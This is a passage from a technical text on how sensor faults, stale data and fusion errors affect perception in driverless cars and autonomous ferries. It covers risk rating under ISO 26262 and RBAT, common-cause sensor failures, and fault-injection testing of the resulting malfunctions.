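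### Why a frozen image is worse than no image

Total loss of a sensor's data is usually easy to detect because the sensor sends data at a known rate. If a camera that should send ten frames a second has sent none for 0.3 s, a simple timer can detect the failure, and the car can slow down and rely on its other sensors.

A frozen camera can pass the same check. Its frames arrive on time and may carry new timestamps, and the detector finds the same sharp objects with the same high scores. Suppose the image freezes when a stationary car is 45 m ahead. The driverless car approaches at 15 m/s, but in the image the distance stays at 45 m. If the tracker relies on the camera alone, it will calculate that the stationary car is also travelling at 15 m/s, which is a normal speed in traffic. The driverless car therefore does not brake, and it hits the other car three seconds after the image froze.

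Total loss of sensor data is harder to recognise when it resembles an empty scene. The taxonomy by Possenti and colleagues includes a software crash that halts a sensor's data. In the fault-injection toolkit released with it, this crash makes the camera repeat its last good frame, while the lidar and radar deliver empty scans. An empty lidar scan on a road should raise an alarm because the road surface normally returns points, although a wet surface can absorb enough laser light to make the ground disappear from the scan. On open water, however, an empty radar picture may be correct.

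Degraded data are the hardest to notice because they are partly right and often change slowly. Possenti and colleagues warn about gradual calibration drift, since the system keeps operating while its sensors agree less and less. If a lidar's range shrinks by a metre a week, each day's scan will look like the previous day's. To detect the loss, engineers would have to compare the lidar's current range with its range when new.

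### Five origins of sensor faults

Possenti and colleagues sort faults by root cause into five categories: hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic. The calibration category covers errors in the values that describe a sensor's optics, aim and position on the vehicle. The software category covers only faults in software inside the sensor or supplied with it, so it excludes faults in the detector. Each cell below gives a cause, the symptom in the data and the effect on detection. The effects are partly inferred from the symptoms, because Possenti and colleagues tested no detectors.

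| Origin | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Pixels on the image chip die; fixed dark or bright dots appear; an object only a few pixels wide may lose its outline | The scanning mechanism wears; the field of view narrows; objects near its edge appear late or never | The receiver's amplifier weakens; all echoes shrink; a kayak's echo falls below the detection threshold |
| Environmental | Raindrops sit on the lens; patches of the image blur; objects behind them go undetected | Mud covers part of the window; every scan has the same blind patch; objects there never appear | An echo bounces off a wall; it takes a longer path; a ghost object appears farther away |
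| Calibration | The correction for lens distortion is wrong; straight lines bend; objects near the edge appear in the wrong place | Vibration shifts the mounting; the whole point cloud moves; objects no longer match the camera image | The antenna points one degree off; every bearing is wrong; an object 100 m away appears 1.7 m to the side |
| Software | The image processor fails to reconstruct colours; the image looks blocky; labels become unreliable | A filter discards valid points in a band of distances; the scan has a gap; objects vanish as they cross it | Processing inside the sensor is slow; the target list is out of date; moving objects appear where they used to be |
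| Synergistic | Moisture condenses in a cracked lens; the distortion keeps changing; objects come and go | An unsteady scanner works in fog; blind spots move about; tracks break | Heat bends the radar's packaging near reflective walls; ghosts shift with the temperature; the car brakes for nothing |

Fog and a failing laser can both weaken lidar returns, but fog weakens distant returns more than near ones. To model fog, Possenti and colleagues multiply the strength of each return by exp(−2*σr*), where *r* is the distance to the object in metres and *σ* measures how strongly the fog weakens light per metre. For a visibility of 100 m, *σ* is about 0.039, so a return from 10 m away keeps 46% of its strength, while one from 45 m keeps only 3%. A laser that has lost half its power weakens both returns by half. Comparing returns from different distances can therefore help an engineer decide whether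 the lidar needs a new part or fog is weakening the signal.

The usual protection is a second type of sensor, which works well when low sun blinds a camera but doesn't affect the radar. Possenti and colleagues expect it to work less well against three of the five origins, namely software, calibration and synergistic faults. Software faults can delay or corrupt data before fusion begins. After a calibration fault, each sensor seems to work correctly on its own, but the sensors give different positions for the same objects. Synergistic faults can look like ordinary clutter, so fusion may treat false objects as real.

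### How far old data misplace an object

The error in an object's reported position is roughly its speed multiplied by the age of the data. An object moving at 30 m/s is 6 m from its reported position after 0.2 s. For a ship travelling at 20 knots (10.3 m/s), the error is about 309 m if its AIS report is 30 s old. Reports can be this old even when all equipment is working normally, since many small craft with AIS transmit only every 30 seconds.

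Car sensors also supply old data in normal operation. The research car that Possenti and colleagues describe has a radar that scans four times a second and a camera that takes ten frames a second, so the latest radar scan can be almost 0.25 s old when a new camera frame arrives. A rotating lidar adds a smaller error, because the points in one scan come from different moments. If one turn takes 0.1 s, a car at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m between the first point and the last.

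If the software has the time of a sensor measurement and the object's speed at that time, it can shift the object's estimated position forward by the speed times the age of the data. The remaining error comes from any change in the object's speed or direction since the measurement. For a steady acceleration *a* and an age *t*, this error is ½*at*². A vehicle that starts to brake at 6 m/s² just after the measurement will be only 0.12 m from its predicted position after 0.2 s. Without the correction, the error would be nearly 6 m.

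The correction is much less reliable for the ship. If the ship begins to turn at one degree per second just after its AIS report, it will be about 80 m from its predicted position 30 s later. The error grows with the square of the report's age, so halving the age would cut the error to about 20 m.

When software corrects object positions for delay, a wrong timestamp can introduce an error. If a fresh frame's capture time is recorded 0.2 s too early, the software will shift an object moving at 30 m/s by 6 m, away from a position that was right. Clocks that drift apart can cause this without any sudden failure. At a drift of 20 microseconds per second, two clocks differ by 72 ms after an hour, which is equivalent to about 2 m for the same object.

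### One object in two places, or two objects in one

Many systems detect objects with each sensor separately and then combine detections that lie close together. Suppose a car's fusion software combines camera and radar detections less than 2 m apart. A van crosses the junction ahead at 15 m/s, and the radar data are 0.2 s older than the camera data. The two detections are therefore 3 m apart, so the software doesn't combine them and the world model contains two vans.

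The duplicate may cause unnecessary braking or prevent necessary braking. If the car brakes hard only when two sensors agree on an object, it will not brake hard for either copy of the van, because only one sensor supports each copy. Possenti and colleagues list late data combined with reflected radar echoes as a synergistic fault that produces duplicate targets.

Old data can also cause fusion software to merge two objects. In the ferry's worksheet, a 10 s old AIS report places a motorboat 100 m behind its true position. Suppose a kayak is there. The camera detects the kayak but misses the motorboat because of glare, so the fusion software combines the camera detection with the AIS report. The world model now contains a single vessel, with the kayak's position and the motorboat's class and speed, and shows nothing at the motorboat's true position.

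A wider matching distance would join the two vans but would also merge more neighbouring objects. Correct timestamps help with both problems. If the software shifts the AIS report forward by 100 m, the report no longer matches the kayak, and the motorboat appears roughly where it is, at least until it changes course or speed.

### What stale data did to recent detectors

Some networks combine data from several sensors before they detect anything, so they have no separate detections to mismatch. In these networks, a pedestrian's lidar points may line up with empty pavement in the camera image, and the network may miss the pedestrian.

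In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested such a network at Zoox. In a 30-minute recording from a busy place, they found that the camera or the lidar data were sometimes one frame (0.1 s) behind. They then tested the network with camera images that were always 0.1 s old. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of real objects detected with the share of detections that are correct.

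| Camera input | Pedestrians | Cars | Cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 28.2% | 52.8% | 32.1% |
| 100 ms old | 6.3% | 36.6% | 14.1% |
| 100 ms old, network trained with some stale data | 26.8% | 52.1% | 32.1% |
| None | 30.1% | 52.9% | 30.9% |

With stale images, the original network detected 5.7% of pedestrians, down from 37.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest that smaller objects are more vulnerable to misalignment, which makes geometric sense. A car moving at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m in 100 ms. If nothing corrects for that movement, the lidar points of a pedestrian half a metre wide can miss her completely in the image from a side camera. The points of a parked car 4.5 m long would still cover two-thirds of the parked car.

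This network gave far better results with no camera data than with stale images, which contradicted its other inputs. But Fan and colleagues had trained it to handle gaps by randomly removing one sensor's data, and they report that removing the lidar data worsens the results much more than removing the camera data. The test also covered only road users, and a car without a camera cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. Fan and colleagues recommend using stale data with the retrained network up to a limit such as 150 ms, and dropping anything older.

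Both versions of the network received the time difference between the camera image and each lidar or radar point. The original version still failed, presumably because it had never learned how to interpret large differences. The retrained version needed only about one stale training example for every 80 normal ones. When Fan and colleagues raised the ratio to around one in five, performance worsened even when data arrived on time.

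Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncBEV*, delayed the lidar instead, by up to 0.5 s, which they consider an uncommon but serious case. They used nuScenes, a public collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore. Its detection score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it describes them. For a detector called CMT, they report these scores:

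| Correction | All objects, lidar on time | All objects, lidar 0.5 s late | Static objects, 0.5 s late | Moving objects, 0.5 s late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 43.2 | 44.2 | 26.1 |
| For the car's own movement | 72.9 | 63.3 | 67.5 | 26.8 |
| Retraining on late data | 71.5 | 67.6 | 65.4 | 41.5 |
| For the car's and the objects' movement | 72.5 | 70.0 | 67.6 | 43.4 |

With the lidar on time, CMT scored 69.0 on static objects and 47.5 on moving ones. Correcting for the car's own movement therefore almost restores the score for static objects but barely improves it for moving ones, which are usually the more urgent problem.

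The last row shows the method that Wang and colleagues propose. They add a module that estimates a velocity for each patch of ground, seen from above, and multiplies it by the known delay to work out how far to shift the data. The module slows the detector from 6.7 to 6.3 frames a second. CMT scored higher with the module on data 0.5 s late than without it on data 50 ms late.

Retraining CMT without the new module achieved most of the same gain. With a second detector, UniBEV, retraining did worse than simply correcting for the car's own movement (54.5 against 58.9 for all objects at 0.5 s), while the new module reached 63.3. A developer therefore cannot assume that a remedy that worked for one detector will work for another.

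These results probably overstate how well the remedies work. Wang and colleagues created the delay by substituting older lidar scans, because the makers of nuScenes had discarded badly synchronised scenes. The module also received the correct delay every time, and only one type of sensor was late. A clock error would give the module the wrong delay, and neither team reports testing this.

### Salt, clutter and false positions at sea

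Sea spray dries on a camera's window and leaves salt, which scatters light and lowers contrast. The film builds up gradually during a crossing, so a ferry's camera may still detect large ships long after it has stopped detecting kayaks. Possenti and colleagues also list salt and humidity as causes of corroded seals, which let water into a sensor's housing. Months after salt first degrades a camera's images, this water can cause a short circuit that stops them altogether.

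Sea clutter can hide a small boat from the ferry's radar. It is strongest close to the ferry, where there is least time to react. Rain also causes clutter. Quay walls and large hulls reflect echoes, so a radar in a harbour may show false targets as well as miss real craft.

AIS can fail in more ways because the data come from another vessel. A kayak normally has no transmitter, and a crew can switch theirs off, so a missing signal does not show that the water is clear. A transmitter can also send a false position if its own satellite receiver is faulty. A standard AIS position report gives the second at which the ship fixed its position but not the minute, so a report delayed by exactly 60 s in a relay on shore still looks current. A ship travelling at 20 knots would then be about 620 m from where the ferry's software places it.

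The ferry also needs its own position, usually from satellites. A wrong position is more dangerous than a lost signal, which the receiver can report. Suppose interference makes the receiver place the ferry 100 m too far east. The radar still measures other vessels correctly, but the software calculates where AIS vessels are relative to the ferry by subtracting the ferry's position from theirs, so they all appear 100 m too far west. Every vessel's AIS position is then offset from its radar echo by the same distance in the same direction, which suggests a fault in the ferry's receiver rather than in one ship's transmitter.

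This clue disappears if the interference shifts every vessel in the harbour by the same amount. The errors then cancel, so AIS and radar show the other vessels in the same places relative to the ferry. But the ferry's position on the chart is still wrong by 100 m, and it may run aground. Comparing the radar picture with the charted positions of fixed objects such as piers could reveal the error.

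### Losing the remote operator

Losing the link to a remote operator leaves the world model unchanged, but nobody on shore can correct it any more. A slow link delays both the video and the operator's commands. If the video is 2 s old and a motorboat is closing at 16.5 m/s, the boat is 33 m nearer than it looks on the operator's screen.

In the earlier calculation for this motorboat, detection at 1,000 m left 21 s to spare if an operator needed 20 s to take over, so a 21 s interruption would use up the whole margin. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, give instant human takeover of an autonomous vehicle as an example of a duty that is unrealistic to assign. It is also unrealistic to expect instant takeover from a ferry operator whose screen has just come back on.

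Porter and colleagues illustrate their method for tracing responsibility with a hypothetical fatal collision between a crewless vessel in autonomous mode and a conventional crewed one. They suggest counting a condition as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the event. This test suits input failures, which often do harm only in combination with other conditions.

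As another example, suppose the ferry hits a motorboat after receiving an AIS report that was 10 s old. The software did not correct the report for its age, and clutter hid the boat's radar echo. Under the test, each of these three conditions was a cause if together they were sufficient for the collision and removing any one would have prevented it. An investigator who recorded only "late AIS message" would miss two other places to put a safeguard.

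The ferry's software can be a cause too, but Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot be morally or legally responsible. Blame and liability can therefore fall only on people and companies, such as whoever decided how old an AIS report could be before the ferry stopped relying on it. Porter and colleagues also want duties to be clear and achievable. "Use recent AIS data" is too vague, but a developer could implement and test a rule that the ferry must slow down whenever a nearby vessel's last AIS report is more than 40 s old and radar does not confirm its position.

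## How to rate the malfunctions by risk

The ferry worksheet has seventeen rows for a single function, and a study of a whole car or ship would have far more, so the team has to decide which malfunctions to deal with first and how much effort to put into each. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 bases this decision on three estimates: how serious the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and whether anyone could still prevent the harm.

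### Severity, exposure and controllability

Analysts rate a malfunction together with a driving situation. A camera that freezes in a parked car is harmless, but the same fault in a car approaching a queue of traffic may kill someone. "Camera freezes" therefore has no rating of its own. Abbaspour and colleagues list the classes from which the analysts choose:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
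|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | | High probability | |

Exposure refers to the situation, such as approaching stopped traffic. How often the camera actually freezes plays no part in the rating.

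The three classes together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Higher levels have stricter requirements for designing and testing the parts involved. A rating of QM, for "quality management", is below A and means the developer's ordinary quality procedures are enough. The standard lists all 36 combinations in a table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total below 7 gives QM, 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Abbaspour and colleagues rate unintended airbag deployment as D, failures of front or rear-view cameras as B, and failure of both rear lights as A.

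### Three malfunctions, with and without a driver

We can try the rating scales on three of the malfunctions described earlier. In the first, the software labels a cyclist a pedestrian and wrongly predicts that the car's path will stay clear. In the second, it detects a pedestrian half a second too late and the car hits her at 34 km/h. In the third, the camera image freezes and the car drives into a stationary car at 54 km/h. Strictly, ISO 26262 covers only the third, and only if a fault froze the image, but we can use the same scales to compare all three.

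| Malfunction | S | E | C with a driver | Level | C without a driver | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist labelled a pedestrian | 3 | 3 | 2 | B | 3 | C |
| Pedestrian detected late | 2 | 4 | 3 | C | 3 | C |
| Frozen camera image | 2 | 4 | 1 | A | 3 | C |

An attentive driver has three seconds to notice that the vehicle isn't slowing for the stationary car, which is plenty. In the cyclist case, the driver has two seconds. In the late-detection case, the driver has almost no time, because the pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the driver sees her no earlier than the camera does.

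Without a driver, nobody aboard can correct any of these errors. The frozen camera rises by two levels and the cyclist by one, while the late detection stays the same. All three are now at C, so developers can no longer use the rating to rank them. More generally, nine of the twelve combinations of severity and exposure need no integrity level when controllability is rated 1, but only three need none when it is rated 3. Most serious perception malfunctions in driverless cars will be rated near the top of the scale, and developers will need other information to decide which to address first.

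Analysts can also disagree about the classes. A healthy adult would probably survive a collision at 34 km/h, but a frail one might not, and rating the severity as 3 for that reason would raise the late detection to D. If two analysts differ by one class on each of the three estimates, one can rate the same malfunction D and the other A.

### Rating the limitations of a neural network

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) rates general weaknesses of perception networks instead of single malfunctions. It takes five weaknesses from an existing list and assesses each with two methods side by side. The first is the hazard analysis of ISO 26262, based on severity, exposure and controllability. The second is the threat analysis of the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, based on how much damage an attack would do and how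 feasible it is.

The two assessments start from the same description of the system, in which a network receives camera images and passes a list of objects or a labelled image to the planning software. The analysts then work out how each weakness could degrade the network's function, identify the hazards and threats, classify the risks and choose countermeasures.

| Limitation | Hazard | Security risk |
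|---|---|---|
| Poor generalization | The car fails to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions | High |
| Poor efficiency | Perception is too slow for the car to brake or steer in time | Medium if an attacker changes the scene rapidly; low if output reaches the planner late |
| Poor explainability | Developers cannot find hidden failures | Medium |
| Poor plausibility | False obstacles trigger wrong manoeuvres | Medium |
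| Poor robustness | Crafted inputs cause wrong labels or missed objects | High |

The low security rating for late output shows why the two assessments have to stay separate. Pavlitska and colleagues consider this delay hard for an attacker to exploit and would accept the risk and monitor it. But an overloaded computer can cause the same delay without an attacker, and half a second is enough to turn a safe stop into a serious collision. A team that ranked its safety work by the security ratings would address late output last.

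Pavlitska and colleagues say they based the risk levels on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. Some of these judgements are easy to dispute. For example, they rate planting manipulated images in the training data as easy, but the difficulty depends on whether the developer collects its own images or takes them from the internet.

The assessment also treats the driver inconsistently. It covers cars at levels 3 and 4 of the SAE scale of driving automation. A level 3 car can prompt its driver to take over, while a level 4 car needs no driver within its ODD. The assessment rates controllability 3 for crafted inputs because there is no driver to fall back on at level 4 and above, but 2 for false obstacles because the driver may regain control. A driverless car needs a 3 for both. Changing the false-obstacle rating to 3 raises the integrity level by one step,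 unless the total is still too low for any integrity level.

A single rating for a whole weakness is also coarse. "Poor generalization" covers both an unfamiliar lorry lying across the road and an unfamiliar litter bin on the pavement, but the vehicle needs to brake only for the lorry. The method can suggest where to direct research, roughly as Pavlitska and colleagues intended, but engineers still have to rate each row of their worksheet.

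### Hazards behind a QM rating

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that a component rated QM can still cause harm, although developers sometimes assume it cannot. Their evidence is the hands-off driving example described earlier, in which the unsuitable road runs close to a motorway and the software wrongly places the car on the motorway. The car then leaves its lane and hits something.

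They put severity, exposure and controllability all at 2. The total is 6, so the result is QM. Under ISO 21448, however, an event needs a closer look at its remaining risk if both severity and controllability are above zero, and exposure doesn't enter into this first check. (Abbaspour and colleagues sometimes write "or" instead of "and". The "and" in their worked example makes more sense, since an event with zero severity injures nobody.)

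The argument is stronger than their single example suggests, because low exposure is a poor reason to discount an insufficiency. Suppose the car spends 0.5% of its time on roads beside motorways. A random hardware fault has only a 1 in 200 chance of occurring there. But the car can confuse the two neighbouring roads only there, because the motorway's proximity triggers the confusion. Exposure still limits how often the car meets the trigger, but the malfunction and the dangerous situation occur together because of that trigger, not by chance.

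The example refutes a common misreading of QM that can lead a team to stop at the first standard and never apply the second. It does not prove that the function is unacceptably dangerous, because the size of the remaining risk is an assumption. It also does not reveal a gap in the standards, since a developer who applied both as written would have found the hazard.

The safety requirements they derive show how much work remains after the rating. The software must judge correctly whether the car is on a suitable road at least 99% of the time, and must make no more than one false judgement in ten hours. If it makes five judgements a second and each counts separately, it makes 180,000 in ten hours. The first requirement would allow 1,800 errors in that time and the second only one, so software that meets the second also meets the first.

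Abbaspour and colleagues also mention a possible target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false judgement in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. The car would meet the target only if at most one in 1,000 false judgements led to an undesired event. They do not estimate that proportion.

### How RBAT rates risks on ships

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned DNV, a company that sets technical rules for ships and checks compliance, to develop a method for rating the risks of autonomous and remotely controlled vessels. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method in nineteen steps. The central questions are how severe the worst credible outcome would be and how effectively the ship could prevent it once something had gone wrong.

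Severity has five grades, from a single minor injury to multiple fatalities. Effectiveness is rated "low" for a system with little or no ability to recover from its own failures and "moderate" for one with built-in recovery. One independent measure that can prevent the accident raises the rating to "medium", a second to "high", a third to "very high" and a fourth to "extremely high". A measure counts only if it works regardless of what caused the problem and does not rely on the system that failed or on another measure that has already failed.

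The current version adds exposure, rated at three levels adapted from ISO 26262. Exposure is low if the dangerous condition, such as nearby traffic, is present for less than 1% of the operating time in that phase of the voyage, and high if it is present for more than 10%. A matrix then gives a low, medium or high risk. The operator must reduce a high risk whatever the cost, and a medium one as far as reasonably practicable.

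Kvinnesland and colleagues show why the malfunction with the worst possible outcome is not always the most urgent. A speed limit of 5 knots in harbour can reduce the harm from a collision between two ships from multiple fatalities to serious injuries, but a kayak's occupants may die even in a slow collision. Kayaks may also be invisible to radar, so fewer measures can be counted as reducing the risk. The remaining risk can therefore be higher for the kayak than for the ship, even though kayaks are less common and carry fewer people.

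Suppose sun glare hides a kayak from the harbour ferry's camera network. An operator ashore who watches video from the same camera may not be an independent measure, because the glare may hide the kayak from the operator too. A thermal camera with its own detector is a better candidate, provided it can detect a paddler at 200 m.

### A passenger ferry with no independent safeguard

EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022) includes a small uncrewed passenger ferry that runs between Aker brygge in Oslo and the island of Hovedøya. ("MASS" stands for maritime autonomous surface ships.) In one scenario, the ferry's navigation system produces wrong values that are within the normal range, so no alarm sounds. The remote operator supervises passively, intervening only when an alarm requires it.

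The worst outcome is a collision with multiple fatalities. The ferry has built-in recovery but no independent measure, since nothing would prompt anyone to use one. Effectiveness is therefore only moderate, and the risk is high. Many malfunctions of learned perception would follow the same pattern. For example, if the system gives a kayak a stable, confident label of "buoy", that output is also within range but wrong.

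In a contrasting case, a cargo ship loses its object detection through a hardware failure. The worst outcome is again multiple fatalities, but an operator is actively watching and can intervene, and the ship can hold its position or drop anchor. These measures are very effective, and the risk is medium. The comparison favours active supervision, but the cases also differ in the type of failure and in how much of the ship's control system they cover, so we cannot tell how much supervision contributed.

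Five DNV employees produced these ratings in three half-day workshops, followed by some desk work. Since DNV had also developed the method, the exercise shows that people can use it, but not that its ratings are accurate. The team rated severity as multiple fatalities in most cases, so severity did little to distinguish the risks, just as controllability does little to distinguish them for a driverless car. The later method accounts for speed limits and exposure, which should spread the ratings out.

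### Why RBAT leans less on failure probabilities

Engineers can predict how often a radar amplifier will fail because thousands of similar amplifiers have already worn out, but they have no comparable failure rate for a detector that has never learned to recognise towed barges. Kvinnesland and colleagues explain that such flaws are typically present in every copy of the system from the first day and stay hidden until the right circumstances occur. Analysts using RBAT therefore assume that the initial failure has happened, without estimating its likelihood, and examine what would stop the accident.

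This suits learned perception, for which any stated probability would probably be a guess. The method still uses probability, though. Exposure is an estimate of frequency, and the rule that each measure adds one level comes from IEC 61511, a process-industry standard in which each step up in safety level means roughly a tenfold lower chance of failing when needed. An analyst who counts two measures in effect assumes a hundredfold reduction without having measured either. Kvinnesland and colleagues also allow a conventional matrix of probability and severity where the initial failure is unrelated to control software.

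### What two sensors are worth

Counting safeguards is a sound way to rate risk only if the safeguards fail independently. If the ferry's camera and radar each miss one vessel in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same vessel in one case in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a shared cause that affects both at once. If *p* is the miss rate of each sensor and *β* is the shared fraction, the joint miss rate is

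*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

The first term is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The second, for misses that coincide by chance, is 0.00095², or about 0.0000009. Their sum is about 5.1 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the rate for independent sensors. If the ferry meets 20,000 vessels a year, both sensors miss the same one about once a year instead of once in fifty years.

The 5% is an assumption for the calculation, not a measured figure for cameras and radars. Even if only one miss in 1,000 has a shared cause, the joint rate doubles. A third sensor exposed to the same causes hardly helps, because the first term stays the same. Reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% cuts the joint rate to 1.1 in 100,000.

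Kvinnesland and colleagues describe four ways in which safeguards can depend on each other. The right-hand column applies them to perception.

| Type of link | Example for ships | Possible equivalent in perception |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parts | Two programs run on the same controller | Camera and radar share a fuse |
| Surroundings | Fire, flooding or radio jamming affects both systems | Spray coats the camera window while rough water hides small boats from radar |
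| Reliance on a third system | Two functions need the same power management | Both sensors take their timestamps from one faulty clock |
| Common design | Two satellite receivers fail on the same unexpected input | Two networks learned from the same images, none of which shows a towed barge |

Shared surroundings can make two sensors more likely to fail together, even when no single event disables both. Suppose heavy rain falls 1% of the time and each sensor then misses one vessel in 20. In other weather each misses about one in 2,000, so each sensor's average miss rate is about one in 1,000. Even if the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather, the rate at which both miss the same vessel is 0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005², or about 2.5 in 100,000. That is about 25 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying the average miss rates, and nearly all of these joint misses occur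 in heavy rain.

Diversity weakens some of these links. Kvinnesland and colleagues distinguish functional diversity, which solves the same problem in different ways, from design diversity, which builds the same function out of different components. Two networks with different architectures provide design diversity, but if their developers forgot to specify towed barges, both may miss them. Radar measures something other than the colour and shape that a camera network uses, so it has a better chance of detecting a barge. An error in the software that merges the two can still affect both.

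RBAT does not count a measure that may share a cause of failure with one already counted. In one example, a ship has no valid voyage plan, and three measures could keep it from running aground. Kvinnesland and colleagues count only the first and second because the first and third may share a cause of failure. This rule is cautious and sometimes too strict. If 5% of misses are shared, the ferry's second sensor still cuts the miss rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. Not counting the second sensor ignores this twentyfold improvement, though treating it as independent would overstate the improvement by a factor of fifty.

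Trials are unlikely to show which figure is right. In 10,000 encounters, the camera would miss about ten vessels. Even if the radar had a 5% chance of also missing each of those vessels, there would be a 60% chance that it detected all of them. A team that wants to claim independence therefore cannot rely on a trial without joint failures, and has to check for shared fuses, clocks, weather and training data one by one.

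## How to test the effects by injecting faults

A risk rating is a judgement about what would happen if perception failed. Engineers can check it by fault injection, which means causing the malfunction on purpose, usually in a simulator, and recording what the car or ferry does. The method is much older than driverless cars. For example, hardware engineers have long exposed computer chips to radiation to see how they fail.

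### From a worksheet row to a test

Each test starts with one row of the worksheet, such as the ferry's row in which a kayak is labelled "buoy". The tester chooses where to inject the error, then sets its size, duration and timing. In this example, the tester could overwrite the class in the kayak's world-model entry with "buoy" from the moment the kayak appears until it is 80 m away. A wrong label has no size to set, unlike a position error, which needs one in metres. The scenario can be the earlier crossing in which the mislabelled kayak ended up in front of the bow.

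The tester runs this scenario with and without the injection and keeps everything else the same, including the random numbers that generate the waves and the sensor noise. Without the injection, the ferry should pass at least 50 m from the kayak. If it doesn't, something other than the label is wrong.

The run without the fault also identifies situations in which no perception system could prevent a collision. *Perception Simplex* (2022) describes tests in which a simulated car starts at 5 to 40 m/s with another vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 40 m/s needs 133 m to stop, so if the other vehicle is stationary, braking alone would not prevent a collision at any of those distances, with or without an injected fault.

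The tester should measure four things:

- **Collisions** are the clearest sign of harm, but they are rare even in simulation.
- **Minimum distance** reveals near misses. A ferry that passes 15 m from the kayak has not hit it, but has broken its 50 m margin.
- **Needless stops** matter because a ferry that stops for every wave would have an excellent collision record.
- **Rule violations** include failing to give way, even when the other vessel avoids the collision.

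It also helps to record how long the harm takes to develop, because a safeguard has to act within that time. *AVFI* (2019), which describes an early fault-injection tool for simulated cars, measures the time from the injection to the first traffic violation.

### Where to inject the fault

The tester can damage the sensor data, alter the detector's output or edit the object list.

| Injection point | Example | What the test covers | What it leaves open |
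|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Blur the camera image as dried salt would | The whole chain from detector to manoeuvre | How the ferry would handle errors that this blur did not cause |
| Detector output | Delete the kayak's box in every second frame | Tracker, fusion and decision software | Whether the detector would really miss the kayak |
| Object list | Delete the kayak's entry for three seconds | Decision software | Whether the tracker or another sensor would have kept the kayak in the list |

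The same malfunction can look harmless or dangerous depending on where the tester injects it. If the detector misses the kayak in a single frame, the tracker will normally fill in the missing detection. Deleting the kayak from the object list bypasses the tracker, so the ferry may seem less safe than it is. Blurring the image can make the ferry seem safer than it is, because this particular kayak may still be easy to detect. The ferry then behaves well, but the test doesn't show what it would do if the detector missed a kayak.

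AVFI mainly alters camera images from CARLA, a driving simulator, before the driving software receives them, but it can also change chosen neurons in the network. The tests in *Perception Simplex* alter the detector's output. Nascimento and colleagues edit the list of objects, and they point out that some earlier models of perception errors start from objects that exist and so cannot easily produce phantom ones.

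Editing the object list is probably the best place to begin, because it is fast and works before anyone has trained a detector. The results show which errors would do harm. The team can then use the slower sensor-data tests to find out whether the perception system makes those errors.

### Six malfunctions at a simulated intersection

Nascimento and colleagues simulated a driverless car crossing a one-way street with no traffic lights. Five cars with right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h. The control software predicts when the intersection will be empty, chooses the nearest gap that the car can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts the car's speed so that it arrives in the middle of that gap. OpenDS, an open-source driving simulator, produced the traffic, and MATLAB ran the perception model, the injections and the control software. The perception model included ordinary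 sensor errors in every run.

The researchers combined six types of malfunction with various settings, probabilities and durations to create 200 test conditions, with about 50 runs each. Of the 18,356 valid runs, 9,661 had injection switched on and 8,695 had it switched off as a baseline. The table compares the odds of a collision (the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without).

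| Malfunction | Change to the object list | Collision odds relative to baseline | Reduction in average minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing car removed | 5.20 | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | All cars removed from a sector 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 | 1.72 m |
| Phantom object | A nonexistent car added | 2.23 | 1.60 m |
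| Latency | Data delayed by 0.29 or 0.58 s | 1.81 | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | Distances to the intersection multiplied by a random factor from 0 to 2 | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.52 m |

Overall, injecting faults raised the odds of a collision to 3.09 times the baseline. The published regression figures correspond to collisions in about 1.3% of baseline runs and 3.9% of runs with injection. Missed detections and blind regions were the most harmful, and both remove real cars from the list. None of the six fault types changes only an object's class, so the study does not show how harmful a wrong label is by comparison.

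Linear drift may be more dangerous than this result suggests, because the estimate is based on only about nine collisions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 2.74 times the baseline odds, so the data are compatible with drift slightly reducing the odds of a collision or almost tripling them.

The settings of a fault mattered as much as its type. A rotation of 25° to the right raised the odds to 7.23 times the baseline, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. Nascimento and colleagues suspect that this depends on the direction of the traffic, in which case left would be the dangerous side at a mirror-image intersection. A delay of 0.29 s made no significant difference, but a delay of 0.58 s tripled the odds. When the missing or phantom car was the first or second in the line, the odds rose five- or sixfold, but when it was the third, they fell to about a quarter of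 the baseline. A tester who tested only the third car would have concluded that these malfunctions make driving safer.

The averages in the table also understate the effect of an active malfunction. In half of the conditions, the software activated the malfunction either for the whole run or not at all. The probability of activation was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. About 82% of the runs in these conditions therefore contained no malfunction, but they still count as runs with injection.

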